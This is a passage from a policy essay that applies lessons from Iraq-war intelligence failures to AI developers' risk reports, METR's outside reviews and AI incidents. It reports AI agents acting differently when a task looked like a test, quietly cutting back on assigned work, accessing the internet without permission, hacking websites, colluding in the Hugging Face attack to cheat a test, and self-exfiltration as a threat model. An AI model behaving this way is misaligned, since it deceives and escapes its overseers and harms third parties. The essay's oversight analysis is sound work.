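One success doesn't show that the reforms caused it. The agencies also had new evidence, and the embarrassment over Iraq had given them a strong reason not to exaggerate. Bush wondered whether they were so determined not to repeat that mistake that they underestimated Iran. The error he suspected resembles what Jervis calls overlearning. But a leader would probably say the same about any unwelcome estimate, so his suspicion has to be judged by the evidence on Iran.

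### The removals of 2025

The reforms relied on the Director of National Intelligence to protect analysts. In 2025 the director removed two of the most senior officials responsible for joint assessments.

In March 2025 President Trump invoked a 1798 wartime law to deport alleged members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang that he said was working with Venezuela's government. A National Intelligence Council memorandum of April 7 judged that the government was probably not directing the gang's operations in the United States. FBI analysts generally agreed but thought that some Venezuelan officials were helping gang members travel to the United States, and the memorandum recorded their view. The New York Times reported that Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, had asked for rewriting so that opponents could not use the document against Gabbard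 or Trump. The council's analysts kept their main judgment.

The memorandum became public in early May. About a week later Gabbard dismissed Michael Collins, the council's acting chair, and Maria Langan-Riekhof, his deputy. Gabbard's office said she was working with Trump to end the weaponization and politicization of intelligence.

In August Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, removed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the head of DIA. Two months earlier, a preliminary DIA assessment had suggested that American air strikes had set back Iran's nuclear program by only a few months, while Trump said that they had "obliterated" the sites. Officials cited a loss of confidence in Kruse and did not publicly explain further. Hegseth also dismissed two Navy officers that day, so the link between Kruse's removal and the assessment is an inference. DIA had expressed low confidence in the assessment,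 and the CIA's director said that other intelligence indicated damage that would take years to repair. Even if DIA was wrong, that alone would not be a reason to remove Kruse, because agencies have to be able to report tentative findings.

A writer in Lawfare who was at the White House and the CIA that year describes a wider campaign of firing senior officers in public and revoking clearances for dissent. This is one critical insider's account. The administration says it was removing officials who had themselves politicized intelligence.

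The charge that analysts are working against a policy can be true. Zulauf, the official who handled analysts' complaints under section 1020, wrote in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* that the agencies' surveys and evaluations showed politicization to be rare, but his definition includes analysts who shape their work to oppose a policy. He used his section 1020 authority to write ODNI's *Independent IC Analytic Ombudsman's on Politicization of Intelligence*, on intelligence about foreign interference in the 2020 election. He found that some analysts had been reluctant to bring forward their work on China because they disagreed with the administration's policies.

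Directive 203 offers a fair way to examine an accusation like Gabbard's. Three or more reviewers with no part in the dispute could score the memorandum against the nine standards and publish as much of the result as secrecy allows before anyone loses a job. The weak point is who would appoint them, because the complaints officer reports to one of the director's deputies and the director oversees the standards. If the pressure comes from the director, an analyst needs a body outside that office that can see the original draft, such as the congressional intelligence committees.

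### Matching remedies to the Iraq failures

| What went wrong over Iraq | Most suitable remedy | Support for it |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts about an informant did not reach readers | Formal source reviews by the collecting agencies | Fits the failure closely; in use by 2007; no controlled test |
| Readers could not see how thin the evidence was | Directive 203's rules on sources, assumptions and probability | Groups of reviewers can check compliance; effect on accuracy unknown |
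| Managers discounted real dissenters | Hearing dissenters directly and answering them in writing | Experiments favor sincere dissent over role-play; little evidence on written answers |
| Nearly everyone shared an assumption | Outside skeptics, or a red team if none can be found | Indirect experiments and individual cases |
| Analysts explained away contrary evidence | Analysis of Competing Hypotheses | Several tests found little or no benefit |
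| Leaders dropped caveats or failed to act on warnings | Minuted discussions and a duty to give reasons | Official guidance and assurances; no test of whether leaders comply |

An organization with a limited budget should begin with source reviews and direct access for dissenters. They are cheap, and in 2002 they would have brought out doubts that people already had. I would not spend much on training analysts to fill in tables of hypotheses until someone finds a version that improves their accuracy.

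Agencies could also test most of these remedies internally. They could give several teams the same file on an old case, add a report from a known fabricator and a correct but unpopular dissent, and assign each team a different procedure. After enough cases, they would know how often teams using each procedure catch the fabricator and how often the dissent reaches the final summary.

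## How AI developers review their own risk estimates

AI developers could adopt most of the remedies for the Iraq failures without a new law. Some should work better for a company that can test its own product than for an intelligence agency guessing at a foreign government's secrets. But developers also face problems that the Iraq analysts did not. For example, a model may change its behavior when it recognizes a test.

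### The limits of the Iraq comparison

A developer's commitments are commercial, such as launch dates, contracts and statements to investors. It can usually reverse a decision more easily than a government can recall an army, but it faces pressure from competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had changed its safety framework so that it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Under such a rule, one company's underestimate of risk can lead another to lower its standards.

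Commercial pressure does not always keep AI developers from pausing training over safety concerns. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during an internal hacking test, and the company wanted stronger safeguards before going ahead.

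AI developers can measure how often their searches miss something by planting problems and checking whether they are found. Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage its work, for example by deleting data, and checked whether its audits of new models would expose them. These versions acted openly, so catching them would be little evidence that the audits could catch a more careful model. American agencies could not hide a weapons factory in Iraq to see whether inspectors would find it, so the Iraq analysts could only guess how often searches missed something.

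Models can make such measurements misleading. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a critical commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, describes an experiment on an early version of the company's model Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic trained the model to reward hack, which means getting high scores by cheating. The trained model cheated significantly less when researchers framed a task as a test for cheating, and it often reasoned that it was supposed to refrain. Before this training, the same framing made no significant difference.

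A clean test result is weak evidence that a model is safe if the model would behave well in tests however it behaves elsewhere. But evaluators could repeat the Iraq analysts' mistake by attributing every clean result to the model's awareness of the test, and then no result could reassure them. They should decide in advance how large a difference to expect between runs the model recognizes as tests and runs it does not, and then look for that difference.

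Employees who dissent from an AI developer's risk estimate may think it is too high or too low. A company that protects only those who think it is too low would build in the bias toward warning that Ellen Laipson saw in intelligence analysts.

### Buck Shlegeris's lesson from Iraq

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety research group Redwood Research, drew a different lesson in his 2025 essay *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy*. He writes that before September 11, the officials who wanted to overthrow Saddam were one faction among several, and the administration would never have invaded. Iraq had nothing to do with the attacks, but the attacks seemed to support that faction's general view that hostile states threatened America and that America should use its power, so the faction gained influence. The public had not asked for an invasion until officials began to argue for one, and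 those officials then carried it out badly.

Shlegeris thinks an AI disaster could have a similar effect. If someone used AI to kill thousands of people, the policymakers who gained most might be those who fear that AI will escape human control, even though a human had caused the disaster. They might then choose bad policies or carry out good ones incompetently. By contrast, a commenter on the essay thinks opponents of regulation gained when the Chinese company DeepSeek trained an excellent model with less computing power, although many people argued plausibly that this made controls on chip exports more important.

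Shlegeris says he is not an expert, and one war cannot establish a pattern. But his account explains why a government that had not planned to invade Iraq came to want to, which the inquiries mostly left aside. He focuses on who gains power after a shock, and the natural remedy is to have good policies ready beforehand. The inquiries are more useful for understanding what happens to an estimate inside an institution, whoever runs it. Both lessons would apply after an AI disaster. High estimates of danger would suddenly become welcome, and anyone who doubted them would need the protection that people giving high estimates had needed before the disaster.

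### Who drafts, reviews and decides

Anthropic has published the most about its process. Its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains rules on how the company prepares its risk reports, what it may redact and how it chooses external reviewers. The current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8. An internal Stress-Testing Team reads the full drafts, including the passages that the public will not see.

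Under Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decisions. The company also promised staff an anonymous way to report problems with how it was following the policy. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company, has had the power to request an external review of a risk report. According to Anthropic, the Trust also approves the choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings. When the August report came out, the Trust had not requested a review of it.

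At OpenAI, the main reviewer is the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes it as an internal group of leaders from across the company. The group examines whether safeguards reduce severe risks enough, and can recommend approving a release, testing further or adding protections. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company's leadership then makes the final decision. Above them is the Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors that in September 2024 received the power to delay releases. In May 2026 OpenAI added a governance framework for legal requirements in California and the European Union, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its decisions (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was preparing a new version.

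Once a model reaches a critical level of capability, the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework require a safety case, which is a written argument that the model is safe enough. A corporate governance body must judge the argument adequate before general release.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind sensibly put someone between the evaluators and the final decision, but outsiders usually see only the result. In its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, OpenAI typically reports the advisory group's conclusion but not how the members divided. If the group sends up a single agreed recommendation, it may share the weakness of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, whose members settled their differences by agreeing on wording. An executive who reads that the safeguards are sufficient cannot tell whether everyone thought so or whether two people who had tested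 them disagreed.

### The 2025 pilot report

In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, a model it had released in May. The report was for practice, since the company's rules did not yet require one. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) defines sabotage as harmful actions that the model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe, and rates the risk "very low". Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger reviewed the report for Anthropic's internal Stress-Testing Team, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed it from outside the company. Both reviews endorsed the rating but doubted some of the evidence and arguments.

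The authors answered some points in an appendix, but wrote that they did not endorse every concern and that more time could have resolved some disagreements. This arrangement is better than a dissenting footnote because named people set out their objections at length, in their own words, and anyone can read them beside the report. But the authors did not have to answer every objection, so a reader may not know why they rejected one.

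The report (Anthropic, 2025) rests on three main claims. Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks. It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks. And it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations, though it might misbehave in rare cases. After each claim, the report considers whether deception by the model could have distorted the evidence.

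For the first claim, Anthropic considered whether Opus 4 might be pretending to be unreliable. The company worked out what else would have to be true if it were, and checked whether that was plausible. Earlier models had similar weaknesses and had improved gradually, so models would have had to jump quickly from real unreliability to being both reliable and able to fake the old failures. The CIA's theory that Iraq's rocket was a cover story was never tested this way.

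They also admitted that they were not highly confident they had drawn out Opus 4's full ability at sabotage. Training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning, which was one of the things evaluators read to catch misbehavior. They could not agree on a numerical probability, so they gave none. They listed what the rating relied on, which was the model's limited abilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and monitoring and security that were incomplete. They wrote that substantially weakening any one of these could substantially increase the risk.

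*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) explains that Bowman and colleagues originally planned to make three largely independent cases: the model is not able to cause a catastrophe, it does not want to, and the company would stop it if it tried. Any one of these would have been enough if the other two had failed, but in practice none was strong enough alone. Without monitoring, current models could already do "a lot of quite scary things". The team could not rule out rare lapses in which a model departed from its normal character. No leading developer had all the monitoring it would need for the third case.

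They instead described nine ways in which a model might start a catastrophe, such as tampering with safety experiments or copying itself out of the company's computers, and argued against each separately. This took about six months and conversations with hundreds of people, mostly to find out who would notice a given kind of misbehavior and how fast they would react. They discovered that a file-permissions problem, which nobody had been tracking, mattered to two or three of the nine. A dependency record, which the CIA lacked for Curveball, is meant to reveal this kind of shared weakness.

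Such care takes time, and before the report came out, Anthropic had already released two newer models that the report did not cover. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that in 2026 the company introduced a 24-hour review for Claude Mythos Preview before letting the model work more widely inside the company. A review that short can catch an obvious danger but is unlikely to find a forgotten file permission.

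### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic now regularly publishes risk reports that deal with misalignment, which roughly means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument about sabotage with a claim labeled "Prior expectations", based partly on experience with earlier models. American analysts judging Iraq in 2002 also relied heavily on past behavior, but their readers could not see how heavily. In April Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". The rating can therefore stay at "very low" while the risk rises, and a reader who sees only the rating will miss the increase.

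The August report raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the report also said that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating and that the increase reflected uncertainty.

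Raising the headline rating because of uncertainty is an improvement on the October 2002 estimate, which gave firm Key Judgments even though the analysts knew they had little evidence. But Mowshowitz complains that nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium", and he would lean toward "medium". He also found a flaw in the suggestion that "very low" might still be right. The report treats the total as a sum of several risks, and it rates one of them, the risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned, as "low". If the words have consistent meanings, the total cannot be lower than one of its parts. Directive 203 defines such words for American intelligence analysts, and a developer could do the same.

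Anthropic also had its model Claude Mythos 5 review the draft, which took 24 minutes, with access to internal messages, documents and code. Claude called the assessment candid and largely faithful, but wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude described as among the most informative about alignment. Anthropic published the criticisms, called them fair, and said that some would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time.

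Claude acknowledged that it was reviewing an assessment of Claude models. Its praise therefore deserves little weight, since a model that was hiding something would also have praised a reassuring report. Its criticisms are more useful because they can be checked against the record. Claude also revealed that the decision to raise the rating was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. So the public knows that there was a disagreement, but not who held which view or which assumption they disputed. Readers of the NIE knew more about the dispute over the aluminum tubes.

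The August report also corrected the February report. Between May 2025 and April 2026, filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have blocked. A later search found no clearly concerning misuse. The February report had not considered these platforms, and Anthropic retrospectively raised its February rating for biological risk from "very low" to "low". DIA never made a comparable correction to the papers that repeated the Iraqi major's story. The episode also shows a limit of internal review, because reviewers who check every argument in a report can still miss a danger it omits.

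A developer can avoid an unwelcome conclusion by changing the threshold instead of the estimate. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, but now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The August report said that the company's models might give such groups significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Anthropic may have good reasons for the change, since almost any capable tool helps its users somewhat. But readers need to see what the result would have been under the old threshold.

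Summaries can also soften results without changing them. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 included a British government test in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. Researchers quoted in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* complain that the card reported such setbacks without emphasis, under a reassuring headline. Readers had to go through the whole card to find them, just as they had to reach page 13 of the NIE to learn how little the agencies knew.

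### When several arguments share one assumption

The August report breaks the risk of each kind of misalignment into three factors: the chance that it occurs, the harm it would then cause, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Multiplying small factors to get a very small estimate is legitimate, but it makes it easy to wrongly treat the factors as independent.

Mowshowitz points out that most of the report's claims depend on its first, that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", such as planning or acting without leaving signs that monitors would catch. If that is true, the company would probably have seen any serious misalignment by now, and would probably catch it in time, but if it is false, neither reassurance holds.

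To see how much this can matter, assume a 5 percent chance that a model is good at hiding what it does.

| | Good at hiding (5%) | Bad at hiding (95%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of serious misalignment nobody has noticed | 10% | 0.5% | About 1% |
| Chance that safeguards then fail | 90% | 5% | About 9% |
| Chance of both | 9% | 0.025% | 0.47% |

The correct figure is 0.47 percent, about five times the 0.09 percent that comes from multiplying the two averages, because both failures mostly happen in the same cases. The agencies made a related mistake when they relied on Curveball's story directly for their biological judgment and indirectly for their chemical judgment.

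Anthropic deserves credit for pointing out in its report that many of its other claims would fail if the first were false. The report also says that the first may be wrong. The NIE contained no such warning about the tubes.

The first claim is not easy to support, though. Much of the evidence comes from the reasoning that models write out while they work. During training, the scoring system sometimes received this reasoning by mistake, so it could reward a model for reasoning that looked good. Anthropic estimated this affected 5.1 percent of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7 percent for Mythos 5. It believes the leak made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful to monitors. Redwood Research had already questioned the company's argument in April that its assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model.

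Staff also have to look at the evidence. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's process failures, describes an experiment in which several Claude agents searched for training data that seemed harmless but would make a model misaligned. One agent became uneasy about the task and wrote in the agents' shared notebook that it would stop looking for new techniques and only refine existing ones. Other agents did the same. The automatic scores looked normal, and the researchers found out three days later, when someone wondered why progress was slow and opened the notebook.

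This incident mildly supports the claim that models do not hide things well, because the agent wrote its decision down, but it counts against the separate assumption that people would notice. Mowshowitz gives a worse example, an evaluation in which the AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records. Before then, a statement that monitoring had found no such incidents would have been true, but it would have been little evidence that none had happened.

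### An invented example: one percent or a tenth of one percent

In this invented example, a developer wants to let a new model work unsupervised on its internal computers. The developer fears that the model will break into other organizations' systems and do $5 billion of damage. The draft risk report puts the chance of this over the next year at 0.1 percent, but the evaluation team thinks it is 1 percent.

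The company first makes both sides list the assumptions behind their numbers.

| Assumption | Draft report | Evaluation team |
|---|---|---|
| The model attempts a break-in | 2% | 4% |
| Monitoring misses the attempt | 10% | 50% |
| Nobody stops the attack in time | 50% | 50% |
| All three happen | 0.1% | 1% |

The two sides agree on the last assumption and differ by a factor of two on the first. Most of the dispute is about monitoring. The monitors missed three of the 30 simple break-ins staged for the draft and ten of the 20 subtler ones staged by the evaluation team.

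Next, the company decides whose opinion should count on this point. Six departments must approve the report, and five accept the draft's 10 percent. But four of those five have never tested the monitors, so the report lists them as relying on the draft and gives them no weight here. The company still has to estimate how subtle a real attempt would be. The specialists in model behavior think half of real attempts would resemble the simple ones and half the subtle ones, which gives a miss rate of 30 percent. They also settle on a 3 percent chance of an attempt. The combined estimate is 0.03 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.45 percent.

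This compromise is uncertain because ten misses in 20 staged attempts are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 27 to 73 percent. The summary therefore gives all three estimates, and the evaluation team adds a paragraph that nobody else may edit. The team writes that the monitors missed half of the subtle attempts, that the model might cause a major attack before anyone noticed, and that the company should wait four weeks to improve the monitors.

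The paragraph goes to the head of research, who has to reply in writing, under her own name, before the model starts work. The delay would cost $20 million, which is 0.4 percent of $5 billion. If better monitors would remove the danger, the delay is worth paying for whenever the chance of failure is above 0.4 percent, so she only needs to decide whether it is. She should go ahead if she accepts the draft's estimate, and wait if she accepts the evaluation team's estimate or the combined one, though the combined one is only slightly above 0.4 percent. If she goes ahead, she has to explain why she thinks the chance is below 0.4 percent. She also has to count the damage to other organizations in full, although most of it would never appear in her company's accounts.

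| Step | Iraq failure it addresses | Cost | How it could become a formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption list | Readers could not see that the CIA and DIA had no case for a restarted nuclear program without the tubes | Several days of work; rough guesses may look exact | Authors list fifty harmless assumptions and bury the important one |
| Expert weighting | Agencies that had not studied centrifuges counted as much as the Energy Department | Someone has to tell senior colleagues that their opinion carries no weight | Managers choose the weights that give the answer they want |
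| Unedited dissent | The warning about Curveball weakened each time someone passed it on | More reading for executives; sensitive details reach more people | Every report carries a mild, routine objection |
| Named written reply | Blair knew about the danger of internal fighting, but no minister had to act on it | Executives' time; a record that could be used against the company in court | The reply says only that management has considered the risk and accepts it |

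The company can guard against some of this. It can limit the list to assumptions that would change the decision if they were wrong, and fix the weights before anyone sees the estimates. It can require anyone who dissents to request a specific action, which makes a routine objection harder to write. The head of research should have to address the ten missed break-ins in the reply, and the evaluation team could note in one line whether the reply does so. These rules won't stop an executive who is determined to launch, but she would have to leave a much clearer record of her reasons.

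The legal risk may be the hardest drawback to accept. After a disaster, a signed reply would prove that the head of research had known about the warning, so the company's lawyers might prefer a conversation. John McLaughlin's disputed conversation about Curveball shows why the company should insist on a written reply.

The same steps should apply if the evaluation team thinks the probability of the failure is a tenth of the figure in the draft. At 0.01 percent, the expected damage is $500,000, and a manager who still wants to spend $20 million on a delay should have to explain why in writing too.

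## Outside reviewers who see the unpublished evidence

When the CIA asked outside centrifuge experts about Iraq's aluminum tubes, it chose the documents they read. Reviewers of an AI developer's risk report have a similar problem, because the developer holds the models, test logs and internal messages. METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's pilot report in 2025, has since reviewed several more reports and helped investigate an incident at OpenAI. METR's access has grown, but the companies still control how much of its evidence the public sees.

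### How a review works

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave a small METR team its draft risk report on August 20, 2025, including the passages it planned to redact. Soon afterwards it also shared a draft of the review by its own Stress-Testing Team. METR replied with an "assurance checklist" of assumptions it wanted Anthropic to confirm. One was that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. Another was that training had not penalized the model for writing down reasoning about deception, because such a penalty could teach it to leave that reasoning out.

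METR wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but managed to interview only one before publishing. That person's account broadly matched the checklist, but one interview is weak support for a whole company's answers. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The error affected one of the report's main arguments. In 2002 the CIA turned down a similar chance to check its view of the aluminum tubes.

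Anthropic also asked METR to judge whether the stated reasons for the redactions were sound, whether the redactions balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. METR thought the redactions were small and justified. At METR's request, Anthropic summarized some of the missing information about how its models differed. Anthropic then checked METR's review under a nondisclosure agreement before it was published, and changed nothing.

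METR's standard policy is not to take payment from a company for an independent assessment. This removes one motive for pleasing the company, but METR still depends on the company for access.

Some of METR's work is less independent than a full review. For a preliminary evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days to run a few of its own tests. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text for Anthropic's system card. METR disclosed this process, but readers of the card cannot tell which sentences Anthropic changed.

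### Agreeing with the rating but not the argument

METR has reviewed three of Anthropic's assessments of the risk that a model will cause a catastrophe by acting on its own aims, and agreed with the rating each time.

| Review | Anthropic's rating | METR's main objection | What persuaded METR anyway | Effect on the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (Opus 4 and 4.1) | Very low | The model might pursue bad aims, or recognize a test, without writing anything down | The model's limited abilities; experience with earlier models | Revised before publication; METR's significant objections fell from six to three |
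| March 2026 (Opus 4.6) | Very low | The alignment tests might miss misbehavior | Weeks of public use without a major incident | Anthropic sent METR a revised version |
| October 2026 (models as of July) | Low | The methods might not detect a higher risk | The models' limited abilities | The report had already come out in August |

For its March review, METR (2026) read the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report. METR still had doubts, partly because the alignment tests had missed some minor misbehavior. It wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks. Evidence from public use is legitimate, but METR would not have had it if Anthropic had asked for a review before release, when a warning could have done the most good.

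METR's May 2026 review of another part of Anthropic's February report showed the same pattern more clearly. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D), relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR (2026) thought the survey was too small and too crudely worded to show much, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

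Readers can see these objections because METR changed how it publishes. In 2025 it published only its review of the final draft. METR had raised 17 minor and six significant issues in an earlier version of the review, and it raised nine minor and three significant ones in the published version, but readers cannot see what Anthropic fixed. In March and May 2026 METR published two reviews each time, one of the original report and one of the revised version, and recommended the first. Publishing both keeps a record of the original report's weaknesses, and Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee never gave its readers such a record.

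Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the most critical review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, for METR in October 2026. Their best guess agreed with Anthropic's rating of "low", but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

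METR could not publish the examples, but it could tell readers that the hidden evidence was more worrying than the published evidence. This is especially useful to outsiders, who could not learn it from a statement that some material is missing.

METR's reasons matter because models keep becoming more capable. Like the CIA and the Energy Department in 2002, two parties can agree on a conclusion for different reasons. Suppose a developer and a reviewer both call a risk "low" if it is below 0.5 percent, and both think there is a 1 percent chance that the current model is able to cause a catastrophe. They disagree about whether such a model would try and whether safeguards would fail to stop it. (The numbers are invented.)

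| | Able to cause a catastrophe | Would try, if able | Safeguards fail, if it tries | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, current model | 1% | 2% | 20% | 0.004% |
| Reviewer, current model | 1% | 20% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Developer, next model | 50% | 2% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Reviewer, next model | 50% | 20% | 50% | 5% |

Suppose a developer and an outside reviewer both call the current model's risk low. The next model is much more capable, and the developer can still call its risk low, but the reviewer's estimate is ten times the limit. An executive who remembers only that the reviewer agreed last time will not expect the disagreement. A review should therefore state what would make the reviewer stop agreeing. For METR in October 2026, a large rise in capabilities without better safeguards would presumably be enough.

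### Four companies and one incident

In February and March 2026 METR tried a broader approach. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May. The public report concludes that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them very hard to shut down. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months.

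The companies had no right to approve the public report, though they could redact or anonymize their own non-public information. They received a draft as notice a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. The report opens with a statement that the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes it. METR decided what counted as important, which it admits was a subjective judgment, and some supporting details were removed without any note.

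The companies could also withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of their information. This is a serious flaw, because a company that expected to look bad could leave, and readers of the report would not know that the worst case might be missing. METR could fix this by announcing the participants at the start. Some companies might then refuse to join, but readers could learn something from a public refusal.

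In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI let two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist investigate on its premises for a total of six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that roughly 1,200 agents were communicating with each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test was scored so they could cheat. The investigators had more than a thousand unredacted transcripts to judge this from.

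Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the three investigators to examine only July 7 to 13. The earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and its comments led to changes in structure, emphasis and tone. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they had noted it.

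The inquiry is good evidence about what the agents did that week, but not about how well OpenAI had supervised them or responded. The WMD Commission's mandate left a similar gap.

### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to its own employees'. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what belongs in them. Dmytro Sizov (2026) reports on the Ukrainian site InternetUA that the categories include customer data, legally privileged material and the design of Anthropic's models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction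 is justified.

The first results came out on November 5. One unwelcome finding was that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as the year before, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slowing down, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). METR agreed in a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July had been low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set for this danger.

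According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

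This arrangement is still better than the one that defeated Brian Jones in 2002, because specialists read the secret evidence and can publish their judgment of it. But readers cannot check how METR weighed the evidence, so they have to trust it, as ministers had to trust the intelligence services.

| METR's work | What it could see | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | Unredacted draft, written answers, interviews | Check it before publication |
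| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models and non-public information from four companies | Redact its own information, or leave silently |
| Hugging Face inquiry, August 2026 | More than a thousand transcripts from a limited period | Redact non-public information |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal report only | Veto or redact it; Anthropic did neither |
| R&D assessment, November 2026 | Anthropic's private report and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information; Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |

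METR's access did not grow steadily. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to their October review before the new terms existed, and they describe it as relatively lightweight. Their harshest criticisms therefore come from one of METR's less thorough reviews. Those criticisms are strong evidence that the report's argument was weak, but less reliable evidence about Anthropic's safety practices, which the reviewers saw only through the report.

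### The incident Anthropic found while preparing its files

The search that found the three hacking incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 was incomplete. Anthropic had used AI agents to finish the search quickly, and they missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access.

Anthropic found the missing set in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

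Anthropic's staff, not METR, found the fourth incident, because they had to prepare the evidence for outside review. Preparing for a cabinet committee can have the same effect on the officials who brief ministers. A review can therefore be useful before the reviewer has read anything, but only if the company has to hand over the underlying records. Anthropic could have sent METR a finished report without anyone having to collect the transcripts.

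The discovery also weakens one of METR's own arguments. In March, METR took some comfort from Opus 4.6's weeks of public use without a major incident. The January incident does not contradict this, because it happened in a test of an early version, but it shows that a company can have a serious incident and not know for months. METR's 2025 review had already advised Anthropic to put more effort into finding and documenting incidents if it wanted to rely on their absence.

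### How independent is METR?

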